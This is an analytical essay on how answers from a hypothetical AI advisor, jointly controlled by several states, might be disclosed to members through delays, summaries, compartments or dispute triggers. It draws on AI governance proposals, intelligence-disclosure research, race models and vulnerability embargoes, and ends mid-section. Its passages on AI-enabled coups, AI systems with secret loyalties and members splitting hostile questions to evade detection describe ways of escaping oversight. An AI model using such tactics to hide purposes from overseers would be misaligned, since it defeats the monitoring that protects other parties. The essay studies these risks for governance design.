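# Tiered, delayed and compartmented disclosure of answers from a shared AI advisor

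## What a shared AI advisor is and what open answers are meant to deter

A shared AI advisor is a question-answering artificial intelligence that several states or firms control jointly. Each of them, called a member, has the right to ask it questions. Nobody has built one. The idea combines two existing proposals, one for AI that only answers questions and one for advanced AI controlled by several governments. Combining them raises the problem of who else sees the answer when one member asks a question, which neither proposal settles.

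The advisor's disclosure rule determines who sees which questions and answers, in what detail, and when. Under immediate full publication, every member sees every answer as soon as it exists. This prevents members from using the advisor to gain a hidden advantage, but it also exposes trade secrets and security secrets that firms and states have good reason to keep. Under full confidentiality, only the asker sees the answer, which protects those secrets but leaves open the chance of a hidden advantage. Any disclosure rule between these extremes is a hybrid rule. The practical question is which hybrid rule, or combination of them, keeps most of the deterrence against misuse with the least loss of secrecy.

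### Question-answering AI

Researchers use the term "oracle" for an AI designed to take "no actions besides answering questions" (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*). A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares oracles with genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which act in the world on their own (summarized in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*).

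Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observed that the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents, systems that plan and act for themselves, and proposed a question-answering system called Scientist AI as a safer alternative. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described how it would work. Software first turns source texts into statements, distinguishing "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A trained predictor then takes a question and returns the probability that a given statement is true. Finally, a deployment layer withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too far above the risk of staying silent. A shared advisor would also need to determine at this stage who besides the asker receives the answer.

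Rival governments have a reason to prefer an oracle. Groups with opposed values could not agree on which values to build into an autonomous AI, but according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* they would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. However, a system that needs no view about its users' purposes will serve a hostile purpose as readily as a harmless one, and the same paper concedes that owners could put an oracle to selfish or destructive use. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate human misuse from their safety argument, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the plain-language account from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, repeats this limit. Greater accuracy does not help, because if one state asks how to blind another's radar, a correct answer does more damage than a mistaken one.

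Members could have the deployment layer refuse hostile questions, and probably should in the plainest cases. But they would then have to agree on what counts as harm, the kind of dispute over values that the oracle design had let them avoid. Many hostile questions can also be asked for innocent reasons. For example, a state may ask how a radar could be blinded because it owns the same model and wants to know what an enemy could do to it. Under disclosure, the advisor still answers such a question, but different people know about it.

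Publishing an answer can also change whether it is right. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. When the public saw it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned only from predictions that nobody saw, and it became accurate in those cases but stayed wrong when the public saw its predictions. The correct answer to a question about how people or markets will behave therefore depends partly on how many people read it, which is not true of questions about chemistry.

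### Joint control, and a missing rule

The case for joint control rests on the fear that people might misuse a well-behaved AI. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026 and published as a transcript by 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio said a small group using AI to concentrate power was probably more likely than humans accidentally losing control of AI. He proposes a coalition of governments under a treaty with verification, so that even states that distrust one another could prefer the treaty to having none. In its simplest form, members would promise, among other things, not to use advanced AI to dominate others.

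The research group Forethought describes a much more detailed institution in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026. The proposal defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It is nicknamed "Intelsat for AGI" because it is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network and became a private company in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that countries can build a commercially important technology together.

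It has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight share 15%, and the remaining third is for countries in good standing and later investors. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Forethought intends this imbalance. Its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

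Two physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking the whole project for itself. The datacentres would have kill switches within reach of every founding member's leaders. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. Both safeguards are in the main proposal but not in the draft treaty in the appendix.

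The appendix does have a rule on who may put questions to the finished system. Members and non-member countries in good standing can buy access to the models that the organisation chooses to open up, and countries not in good standing cannot. It has no rule on who may see the answers, or on whether anyone keeps a record of them. Three other provisions come near the subject:

- Countries in good standing receive a commitment that nobody will use the AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but no means of checking that commitment.
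- The organisation owns the intellectual property in its work. That might cover answers, though owning an answer and being allowed to read it are separate matters.
- The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Disclosure of answers is not on it.

On a plain reading, therefore, a simple majority would choose the disclosure rule, and one member has a simple majority. Forethought describes the text as work in progress, expects many of its specifics to be wrong and does not plan to continue with it, so the gap is hardly a considered position. A comment in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* comes closest to raising the issue. The commenter notes that the original Intelsat shared all its technical information and that a version for AGI might share only some. The commenter's example is model weights, though,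 rather than what a member learns by using the model.

The omission matters because the physical safeguards, kill switches and divided weights, work against a member that seizes the system but do very little about one that logs in as usual and asks one hostile question. The other members would not know of the question, and if they found out, their switch would turn the advisor off for everybody.

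### Denial and detection

Suppose five members, A to E, share an advisor, and A asks it three questions. The first is about a better battery formula, the second about weak points in A's own power grid, and the third about how to blind B's early-warning radars without B noticing. The subject of each question is enough to compare disclosure rules, whatever the advisor would answer.

Open answers can deter A from asking the third question in two ways. One is denial, in which others receive the same answer, so A gains no lead. The other is detection, in which others learn what A asked and can object, prepare or punish. Openness also applies to the first two questions, where there is nothing to deter.

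| A's question | Type | If the others receive the answer | If the others learn only the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better battery formula | Commercial | A loses its lead over competitors | Competitors learn where A's research is heading |
| Weak points in A's own grid | Defensive | A possible attacker gains a list of targets | Others learn that A is checking its grid |
| How to blind B's radars unnoticed | Hidden advantage | B can repair the radars, but C, D and E learn the method too | B can protest, add other sensors or retaliate |

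Releasing answers causes most of the loss of secrecy, while releasing the subjects of questions provides much of the deterrence, so hybrid rules are worth considering. Denial requires an answer detailed enough for others to act on, but detection can work from a single line stating who asked about what.

Denial has another weakness. If B needs six months to repair its radars, publishing the answer on the first day removes A's lead but gives three more states a method of attack for those six months. Detection depends on somebody recognising what a question is for, and A can make that hard by asking about the scattering of radio waves in general terms or dividing the problem into several dull questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a related problem with answers, in which two oracles, each restricted to messages too short to be dangerous, could together produce a dangerous one. Questions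 that look harmless individually could likewise serve a dangerous purpose together.

### A simple model of deterrence

A small model allows the rules to be compared on the same terms. It treats A as a calculating member deciding whether to ask the radar question and use the answer. A gains g for each month of exclusive use, when only A can act on the answer, for at most T months. With probability q, the other members recognise the misuse at month t. A's use of the answer then ends and A suffers a penalty L. Because people give less weight to a distant penalty than an immediate one, the model discounts L at a rate r per month.

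If the others recognise the misuse, A has collected g for t months, or for T months if recognition comes after the advantage has already run out. If they never do, A collects g for all T months. A is deterred when the expected gain is smaller than the expected penalty:

g × [q × min(t, T) + (1 − q) × T] < q × L / (1 + r)^t

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| g | Gain per month of exclusive use | 10 |
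| T | Longest possible exclusive use, in months | 12 |
| L | Penalty after recognition | 100 |
| r | Discount rate per month | 2% |
| q | Probability that the others recognise the misuse | Depends on the disclosure rule |
| t | Month in which they recognise it | Depends on the disclosure rule |

The four fixed values are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. Their units are arbitrary, so only the proportions between them matter. The penalty equals ten months of gain, so it is smaller than the 120 that A gains from a misuse nobody ever recognises.

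Detection affects the inequality through q and t. Showing the subject of a question to more people, or to better-informed people, raises q, and showing it sooner lowers t. Denial affects the inequality through T, because A's exclusive use ends once the others have the same answer, even if no one has understood why A wanted it. A rule that releases answers after three months therefore caps T at three months, even if q is zero.

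The model does not discount A's gains, which makes deterrence look slightly harder than it is. It also gives no value to the secrets that A loses on the battery and the grid, so the loss of secrecy has to be counted separately. Its most doubtful assumption is that L is the same for every member. In Forethought's draft treaty, enforcement is a major decision that needs two thirds of the vote. With 52%, the United States could block any penalty against itself, because the draft does not bar members from voting on their own conduct. For a member in that position, L shrinks to whatever the others can impose outside the organisation, and detection deters it much less, whereas denial does not depend on a vote to punish.

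### Four hybrid rules

Four hybrid rules divide the ground between full publication and full confidentiality.

- Under delayed publication, the advisor withholds each answer for a set period, called an embargo, and then opens it to every member.
- Under summary publication, all members promptly receive a short description of each question and answer, while the full text stays closed.
- Under compartmented sharing, a defined group of members, called a compartment, sees a class of answers that the other members cannot see.
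- Under disclosure on dispute, answers stay closed until a trigger, meaning an event or complaint of an agreed kind, obliges someone to open them.

Each form of limited disclosure keeps a different mix of denial and detection. A delay preserves both but postpones them, and A has exclusive use of the answer in the meantime. Summaries give up most of the denial but allow early detection if they are honest enough to reveal the subject. A compartment keeps both effects among its own members, so it does little for B if A's question goes to a compartment that excludes B. Disclosure on dispute may allow no detection unless someone already has grounds for suspicion.

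No shared AI advisor exists, so all the evidence on how these rules perform comes by analogy, from institutions that already decide who may see sensitive information and when, and from AI findings that developers released in stages during 2026. The analogies are imperfect. In most existing institutions, the party that wants to keep a secret also produced it, and its claim to confidentiality rests partly on that. A shared advisor's answers come from a machine that all the members own, so B can say it helped pay for the radar answer. Rules written for human researchers and officials also assume that a discovery takes months to exploit, but a member with a very capable advisor might need only days.

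## The case for publishing every answer and the case for keeping answers private

Writers who worry about secret AI projects have made most of the case for openness. The most developed case for privacy comes from political scientists who study what governments do with evidence that somebody has broken an agreement. Neither group was writing about a shared advisor, so their arguments need some adapting.

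### Publishing every answer

The online essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues against secrecy in AGI development. Its author guesses that three to nine months typically pass between the creation of a new capability and its announcement, and expects the leaders of the first AGI project to lengthen this gap because they fear the public, their competitors and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to dismiss. The author thinks the likeliest outcome is a dangerous system that this group believes to be safe. Even if the system were safe, the group would hold unprecedented power, which it might misuse. For example, leaders who fear a trial for their earlier reckless decisions might ask their AI how to avoid one, which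 is very close to a question someone could ask a shared advisor.

The usual objection to openness is that it makes rivals race harder. The essay rejects this view, which its author once held, on the grounds that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway and that the most important ones will discover the secrets. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. On this account, secrecy keeps information from the people who might restrain a project, but not from a rival with good spies. If a shared advisor's answers were kept private, members with weak intelligence services would be left uninformed, as Congress was. However, one historical case is weak evidence, and secrets that were successfully kept are harder to find.

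Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how private use of AI turns into power. It identifies three risk factors for a seizure of power by a small group: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Exclusive access can arise gradually and for respectable reasons. A project keeps its most dangerous capabilities from the public on safety grounds and releases the rest after a delay. Inside the project, a chief executive or head of state demands unmonitored use in the name of productivity or national security. Meanwhile, AI replaces the researchers who would otherwise have needed access. A few people may then have far better advice than anyone else realises, and advice alone can help them gain power. For example, a head of state could ask how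 to equip the armed forces with AI systems that obey no one else.

A shared advisor removes the worst version of this problem, because every member can ask it questions. But if the answers stay private, only the members that thought to ask a question can use its answer. Forethought estimates that an advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, so a head start of a few months could be an enormous advantage.

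The report recommends that AI projects disclose what their systems can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Ideally, all of this would be public to minimise the risk of a coup. Where publication would endanger national security, enable misuse or expose intellectual property, Forethought would have projects share the information with several trusted groups, including many of the project's employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies, and give the public a redacted version. The essay on secret AGI argues that the public should know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise the people in charge, but that the model weights should be kept from terrorists.

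These advocates of openness therefore do not ask for every answer to be published, so that rule has to be defended separately. Its great advantage is that it needs no inspector. If the advisor sends every answer to all five members at once, nobody has to decide whether A's question about B's radars is hostile. A gains nothing by disguising the question or splitting it up, because B receives every answer anyway. No official needs privileged access to other members' secrets, and no committee has to rule on complaints.

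Rules that depend on detecting misuse are much harder to apply, because hostile and innocent questions can look alike and, as Forethought points out, some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. Under full publication, members need to be assured only that the advisor never answers anyone off the record. Checking this may be technically difficult, but it does not require anyone to judge whether a question is hostile.

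In the deterrence model, if the other members need three days to read a published answer and act on it, the longest possible exclusive use, T, falls from 12 months to about a tenth of a month, and A's largest possible gain falls from 120 to 1. With a penalty of 100, a chance of just over 1% that the others recognise the misuse within a month is then enough to deter A. The calculation overstates the benefit of publication in the radar case, because B's repairs could take months.

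### Keeping answers private

Full publication also exposes the battery formula and the weak points in A's grid. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) offers a theory of why such exposure can defeat the purpose of openness. It covers states that hold private information about whether somebody is keeping an agreement. Revealing that information may bring "incrimination benefits", the political gains from proving that another state broke the rules or that one's own side kept them. It may also bring "adaptation costs", the harm that follows when others change their behaviour in response. A state faces a "disclosure dilemma" when both are present.

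The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows both the benefits and the harms of disclosure. By publicising its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, the United States raised support for President Kennedy at home, showed that the Soviet Union had broken a pledge not to place offensive weapons in the Americas, and encouraged united pressure on Moscow to remove them. The publicity also revealed how American intelligence worked. A CIA memorandum of March 1963 warned that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". That month the agency's director circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Going public was probably still the right decision despite this damage.

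Firms face the same problem when their data could settle a trade dispute. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give details of its firms' input costs because it said disclosure would put them at a competitive disadvantage. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real trade secrets or hiding evidence against itself.

Carnegie and Carson also explain when the dilemma disappears. Disclosure does little harm if others lack the means to exploit the information, if the information is out of date, or if it is about to leak anyway. There is no reason to disclose if nobody's compliance is in doubt. A's question about its own grid fits this last case. Publishing the answer would expose A to serious harm from adaptation and give the other members almost no incrimination benefit.

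A useful question to a shared advisor often contains secrets. Member A cannot ask for the weak points in its grid without describing the grid. If A expects the advisor to publish the exchange, A's safest course is not to ask, and the weak points remain. Full publication would therefore deter questions that members ought to ask as well as hostile ones. It might also push members towards private AI systems, where the other members would learn nothing about the questions or answers.

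Some evidence suggests that states share information under confidentiality that they would otherwise withhold. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and sometimes receives intelligence from its member states, using new data on these disclosures and the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. It found that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led states to share more of it and led to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The decline in suspected facilities suggests that secrecy helped to enforce the rules. However, nuclear programmes are few and the agency gained other powers in the 1990s, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to confidentiality. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, the nuclear policy specialist Acton (2014) judged that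 sharing intelligence creates risks for both the national agencies and the inspectors but is critical to effective verification.

The comparison with an advisor holds only in part. States that brought intelligence to the IAEA were informing on others, whereas an advisor's records would mostly concern the asker's own conduct. Confidentiality would encourage A to ask about B's radars as much as about its own grid. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that their solution gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence, because they choose what to share.

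### When exposure spreads the offence

Exposing a real violation could also do harm. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) describes two ways publicity about rule-breaking can cause more of it. Under the "pessimism mechanism", a state that learns how many others break a rule expects less disgrace from breaking it too. Under the "threat mechanism", a state that learns of a dangerous violation by a rival breaks the rule in self-defence.

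Their formal model has a possible violator, an onlooker, and an enforcer that can see what the violator does and chooses whether to tell the onlooker. The enforcer wants as few violations as possible. It publicises a violation if exposure will make the violator back down, or if the onlooker would obey the rule regardless. It conceals the violation if the violator will not back down and the news would lead the onlooker to break the rule too.

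To test the model, Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents on how the United States handled 13 cases of clandestine nuclear weapons programmes, counting Iraq twice. The United States concealed what it knew in five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990) and publicised it in the other eight, broadly as the model predicts. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that nothing would make Israel give it up. Officials feared that, if this became known, Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or their own weapons, and countries elsewhere would stay out of the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the summer of 1969 President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to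 keep the arsenal hidden.

The secret was never complete. Egypt's president had warned publicly in 1960 of a future Israeli arsenal, and the *New York Times* reported on the weapons in 1970. American officials hoped to prevent official confirmation, which would have forced other governments to respond. If a shared advisor published its answers automatically, governments could no longer pretend not to know. If B received proof that A had asked how to blind B's radars, and nobody could punish A, B's natural next step would be to ask how to blind A's. C, D and E would learn that such questions go unpunished.

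The documents are good evidence of what American officials feared and how they acted on it, but they cannot show that publicity would have led more states to build weapons. Concealment also has a drawback in the model, because an onlooker who knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations may suspect them everywhere. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation, might sometimes reduce this suspicion. Full publication leaves no discretion, so it removes the suspicion but also the option of keeping quiet.

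### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

A well-known mathematical model suggests that information can be harmful even if everybody obeys the rules. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

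Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team does not care who wins. When μ is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues then compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. With full information, the leading team looks at its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A close race therefore produces a reckless winner. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these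 probabilities of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, cutting corners matters more (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The paper is known for its result that teams are always safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. This has little bearing on a shared advisor, because a member always knows what it has asked and learned. The useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capability, as under full confidentiality, and teams that know everyone's, as under full publication. Privacy is safer between bitter rivals when skill matters most, but openness can be safer when enmity is lower and cutting corners gives an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception and add in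 a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

Later work has not always tested the finding. For example, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds only on the full-information case, for ease of exposition. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reply more directly in *Racing to Ruin*, noting that the older race is static. Each team chooses once, so no team can respond to what it sees another do.

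In their own model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If detection is too slow, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and both may keep going until the disaster happens. But when the firms trust each other's rationality only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, and early stopping may become stable again only once detection is faster still.

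*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) introduces a fixed lag between a firm's progress and the moment its rival sees it. Both firms can slow down to match the pace of safety research, which advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed of development. If one firm secretly develops at maximum speed instead, it gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can see it, where L is the length of the lag. For example, if safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of development at maximum speed.

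Restraint fails at any lag when the risk of disaster is low, and can survive any lag when the risk is high enough. At intermediate risk levels, it can hold only if the lag stays below a certain length. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so even prompt disclosure doesn't guarantee restraint. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is itself likely to promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder.

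In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms benefit from seeing how far a rival has gone, without receiving the rival's technology. For a shared advisor, this supports fast detection, but not releasing the full text of every answer.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how fast a member can exploit an advantage. If an answer does most of its damage in the first week, only immediate publication is fast enough. Punishment may fail too, since a member that has gained enough power can ignore it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a lead in AI would bring such a decisive advantage, even if AI began to improve itself rapidly. If those doubts are justified, the other members have time to notice a misuse and respond. Secrets also lose value over time. A battery formula matters less once the product is on sale, and a weak point in the grid matters less once engineers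 have repaired it. How long to withhold an answer therefore depends on whether a legitimate asker's secret loses its value before a hostile asker has finished exploiting the same kind of answer.

The two sides also differ on whether partial information can be trusted. Forethought would let the public see redacted documents if independent auditors can see the originals and confirm that the redactions are appropriate. Carnegie and Carson are more sceptical, because removing sensitive details tends to leave a bare assertion by a state with an interest in the outcome. They would rather have an international body hold and assess the full material. Both proposals depend on someone independent having read the original, which makes the gap between them narrower than it looks.

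It is less clear whether anyone will act on what they learn. The essay on secret AGI concedes that the same small group will still make the decisions, but suggests that a wider range of voices might improve them. In the Israeli case, the United States had the evidence and considerable leverage but concluded that it could not reverse the programme. When nobody is able or willing to act, detection deters very little, and it may even encourage imitation through the pessimism mechanism. Denial does not have this weakness, so the case for releasing the answer itself is strongest when a member is too powerful to punish.

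## Publishing every answer after a fixed delay

Delayed publication gives the asker a head start of fixed length. The US Federal Reserve similarly releases minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after five years. A shared advisor's delay has to outlast most legitimate needs for secrecy, but a delay that long may be too long for fear of exposure to deter a member planning misuse.

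### Setting the clock

Security researchers have the most experience with short embargoes. When they find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker break into software, they usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details later, so that the maker has time to release a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that does this work, has changed its rules for this delay several times, and most of the changes involve choices that the members of a shared advisor would also face.

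The delay can end on a fixed date or when an event occurs. In a 2020 trial, Project Zero published each flaw 90 days after reporting it. Willis (2021) then announced a rule that depended on when a patch arrived. Under this *90+30 policy*, a company that patched a flaw on day 47 gained 30 more days for its users to install the patch, so Project Zero published the details on day 77. If no patch appeared, it published them on day 90. In November 2026 the team returned to a fixed date. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that because of AI, Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and that agreeing with a company on whether it had fixed a flaw often took several rounds of messages. A fixed date requires no such agreement, and software can apply it automatically.

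A shared advisor could also tie publication to events, but it would be safer to set a latest date and let events only bring it forward. The battery answer could open when A's product goes on sale, and the grid answer when A has repaired the weak points. But A controls both events, and a member with something to hide could leave a minor repair unfinished for years. The standing exceptions in Project Zero's new policy only bring publication forward. The team may publish early if others have already made the details public, if the company asks it to, or, under a separate and faster rule, if attackers are already using the flaw.

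Members must also decide whether to publish all answers after the same delay. Silvanovich rejects different delays for more and less severe flaws, because severity affects the damage a flaw can do but not the chance that an attacker will find it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) does vary the delay by severity. For flaws that the AI company reports from January 2027, it allows 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 days for all.

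Following Anthropic's example, members could set a short embargo for answers about weapons and a longer one for commercial research. Somebody would then have to sort the questions, and A would benefit if its question about blinding radars was put in a category with a longer embargo. If questions were sorted by purpose, A could call its question defensive if it owned the same model of radar as B. Sorting by subject is harder to cheat, because the question is about radars whatever A's reason for asking. A single embargo for all answers would avoid disputes over sorting, but it would treat the questions about the battery, the grid and the radars alike.

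### Who has to ask for more time

Every embargo needs a rule for whether material is released if nobody acts. Before 1995, most secret US government records stayed secret until an official reviewed them. In 1995, President Clinton ordered that secret records of permanent historical value be declassified automatically at 25 years old, reviewed or not, unless an agency had obtained an exemption. Agencies found the review so slow that the first deadline moved from 2000 to the end of 2006.

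President Obama's 2009 order kept the 25-year rule, with nine grounds for exemption. One covers current weaknesses in infrastructure that matters to national security, which is close to A's question about its own grid. An agency that wanted an exemption had to persuade an interagency panel. More than 400 million pages were still in a backlog in 2009, partly because a single record can contain information from several agencies, and each may want to check it. Automatic release made agencies read their files, but exemptions and checks by additional agencies slowed the release.

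It makes sense to put the burden on the member that wants more time, because A knows what is in the answer, why it is sensitive and whether the danger has passed. If the burden were on B, C, D and E, they would have to argue for opening an answer they had not seen.

The argument against this is that publication can't be undone, whereas an answer that stays closed too long can still be opened. A small member with few officials might miss a date and accidentally reveal information about its power grid. US patent law shows how important the default can be. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Requests for Nonpublication*, an applicant that wants to avoid publication before a patent is granted must ask when filing. Written Description (2012), a patent law blog, raised the possibility that small inventors were less likely to know this.

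On balance, an answer should be published when its delay ends unless an extension has been granted. The advisor can prevent most accidental releases by warning the asker well before the date and pausing the clock for a week or two once the asker requests an extension. Deciding who grants extensions is harder. In Forethought's design for an international AI project, a simple majority rule would let the United States decide, so it could extend its own embargoes indefinitely. Members should at least exclude the asker's vote and make every extension expire unless they renew it.

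A company that wanted more time had to ask Project Zero, which decided whether to grant it. Until the change in 2026, a company could get 14 extra days only if it committed to releasing a patch within them. Of 1,927 flaws reported after this option began in February 2015, 238, or about one in eight, were fixed during the extra days, according to Project Zero's FAQ (2019, updated July 2025). Google granted longer exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer chips, which took 216 days.

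### Evidence that a deadline speeds people up

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent over a decade letting companies choose when to publish flaws. Many patches took more than six months, and some flaws were never patched. Under the 90-day deadline, companies fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, including any extra days allowed. One company responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled how often it released security updates. These figures suggest a large effect, but they come from the team that set the deadlines, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies fixed the flaws it reported ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

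*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing an unpatched flaw raised the chance that the company would release a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. The study combined records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and SecurityFocus, a website that listed them. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted figures from the same research for 2001 to 2003 and found that the simple curves did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds companies up. Such curves don't adjust for differences between flaws, such as how serious they are, as a statistical model can, but the disagreement shows that the effect depends on the method used. The study also measured the effect of publicity that had already happened, which may be stronger than the effect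 of a deadline three months away.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the name of the company, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expired, but no technical detail (Willis, 2025). The main aim was to alert other companies that build the affected software into their own products and have to pass the patch on to users. If a shared advisor published such notices, B would learn in the first week that A had asked something about radars, months before B could read the answer.

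Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public log of the trial, shows how companies fared with notices and deadlines together. By 3 November 2026 they had fixed 57 of the flaws on that year's list, 54 of them within 90 days and half within 42. Another six flaws were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five of these were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the deadline is at least no more lenient for Google, which runs Project Zero. The effects of the notices and the deadline cannot be separated. A shorter deadline would be harder to meet, since only 36 of the 57 fixes came within 60 days and only 19 within 30.

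People who enforce a publication deadline by hand can also miss it. When Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines, it said it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the people responsible for the software another 30 days. A shared advisor should therefore release answers automatically when the delay ends.

The comparison with software has a serious flaw. Project Zero tells the company at risk on the first day and the public later. Under a plain embargo, A would learn how to blind B's radars on the first day, and B would learn it only when everyone else did. The deadline puts pressure on a software company because it knows about the flaw and can repair it, but B can't start repairing a weakness it hasn't heard of. The software record is good evidence that people act faster when they face a fixed date, but much weaker evidence about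 whether a member with a secret weapon would give up using it.

### What eighteen months of secrecy protects

Patents provide evidence on how much the owners of commercial secrets mind a delayed release. The United States used to keep patent applications secret until it granted the patent. Since 29 November 2000, the American Inventors Protection Act has normally required publication 18 months after filing. Inventors who do not seek protection in countries with the same rule can opt out and keep their applications secret until grant, so their choices show whether they value the extra time.

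In *Disclosing patents' secrets*, Graham and Hegde examined all 1,809,932 applications filed between 1996 and 2005 that had led to patents by mid-2012. Graham, quoted in Techdirt's *Study Confirms That Revealing Secrets, Rather Than Hoarding Info, Is Good*, said that about 15% of small American inventors who sought protection only in the United States chose secrecy, and that the rate for other inventors was not statistically different. The small inventors who chose secrecy tended to have the narrowest patents with the least economic impact. Hegde's business school, NYU Stern, reported that small inventors with the most important inventions were especially likely to choose early publication. Publication can help them attract investors and licensees, and it sets the date from which they can claim provisional rights.

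Research summarised in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, found that patenting, research spending and innovation rose after the change to earlier publication, and that more knowledge flowed from leading firms to those behind them. Critics had predicted that the change would discourage invention, and a group of Nobel laureates had written to the US Senate to say so.

The low rate of secrecy may overstate how relaxed inventors are about publication. Written Description suggested that the rate may be low partly because people accept the default. More importantly, a patent owner has a legal right to stop others from using the invention even after it is published. Inventors who depend on secrecy do not apply for patents, so they are not in the data. If a shared advisor published A's battery formula after 18 months, the other members could start making the battery the next day unless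 A had protected it in some other way.

Patents could shorten the embargo that commercial answers need. If the law allows a patent on an answer that a machine supplied, A needs the embargo only until it files its own application, not for as long as the formula is valuable. That could take weeks rather than years. The grid has no similar protection, because no legal right will stop an attacker from using a list of weak points.

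### Reporting delays and backdated share options

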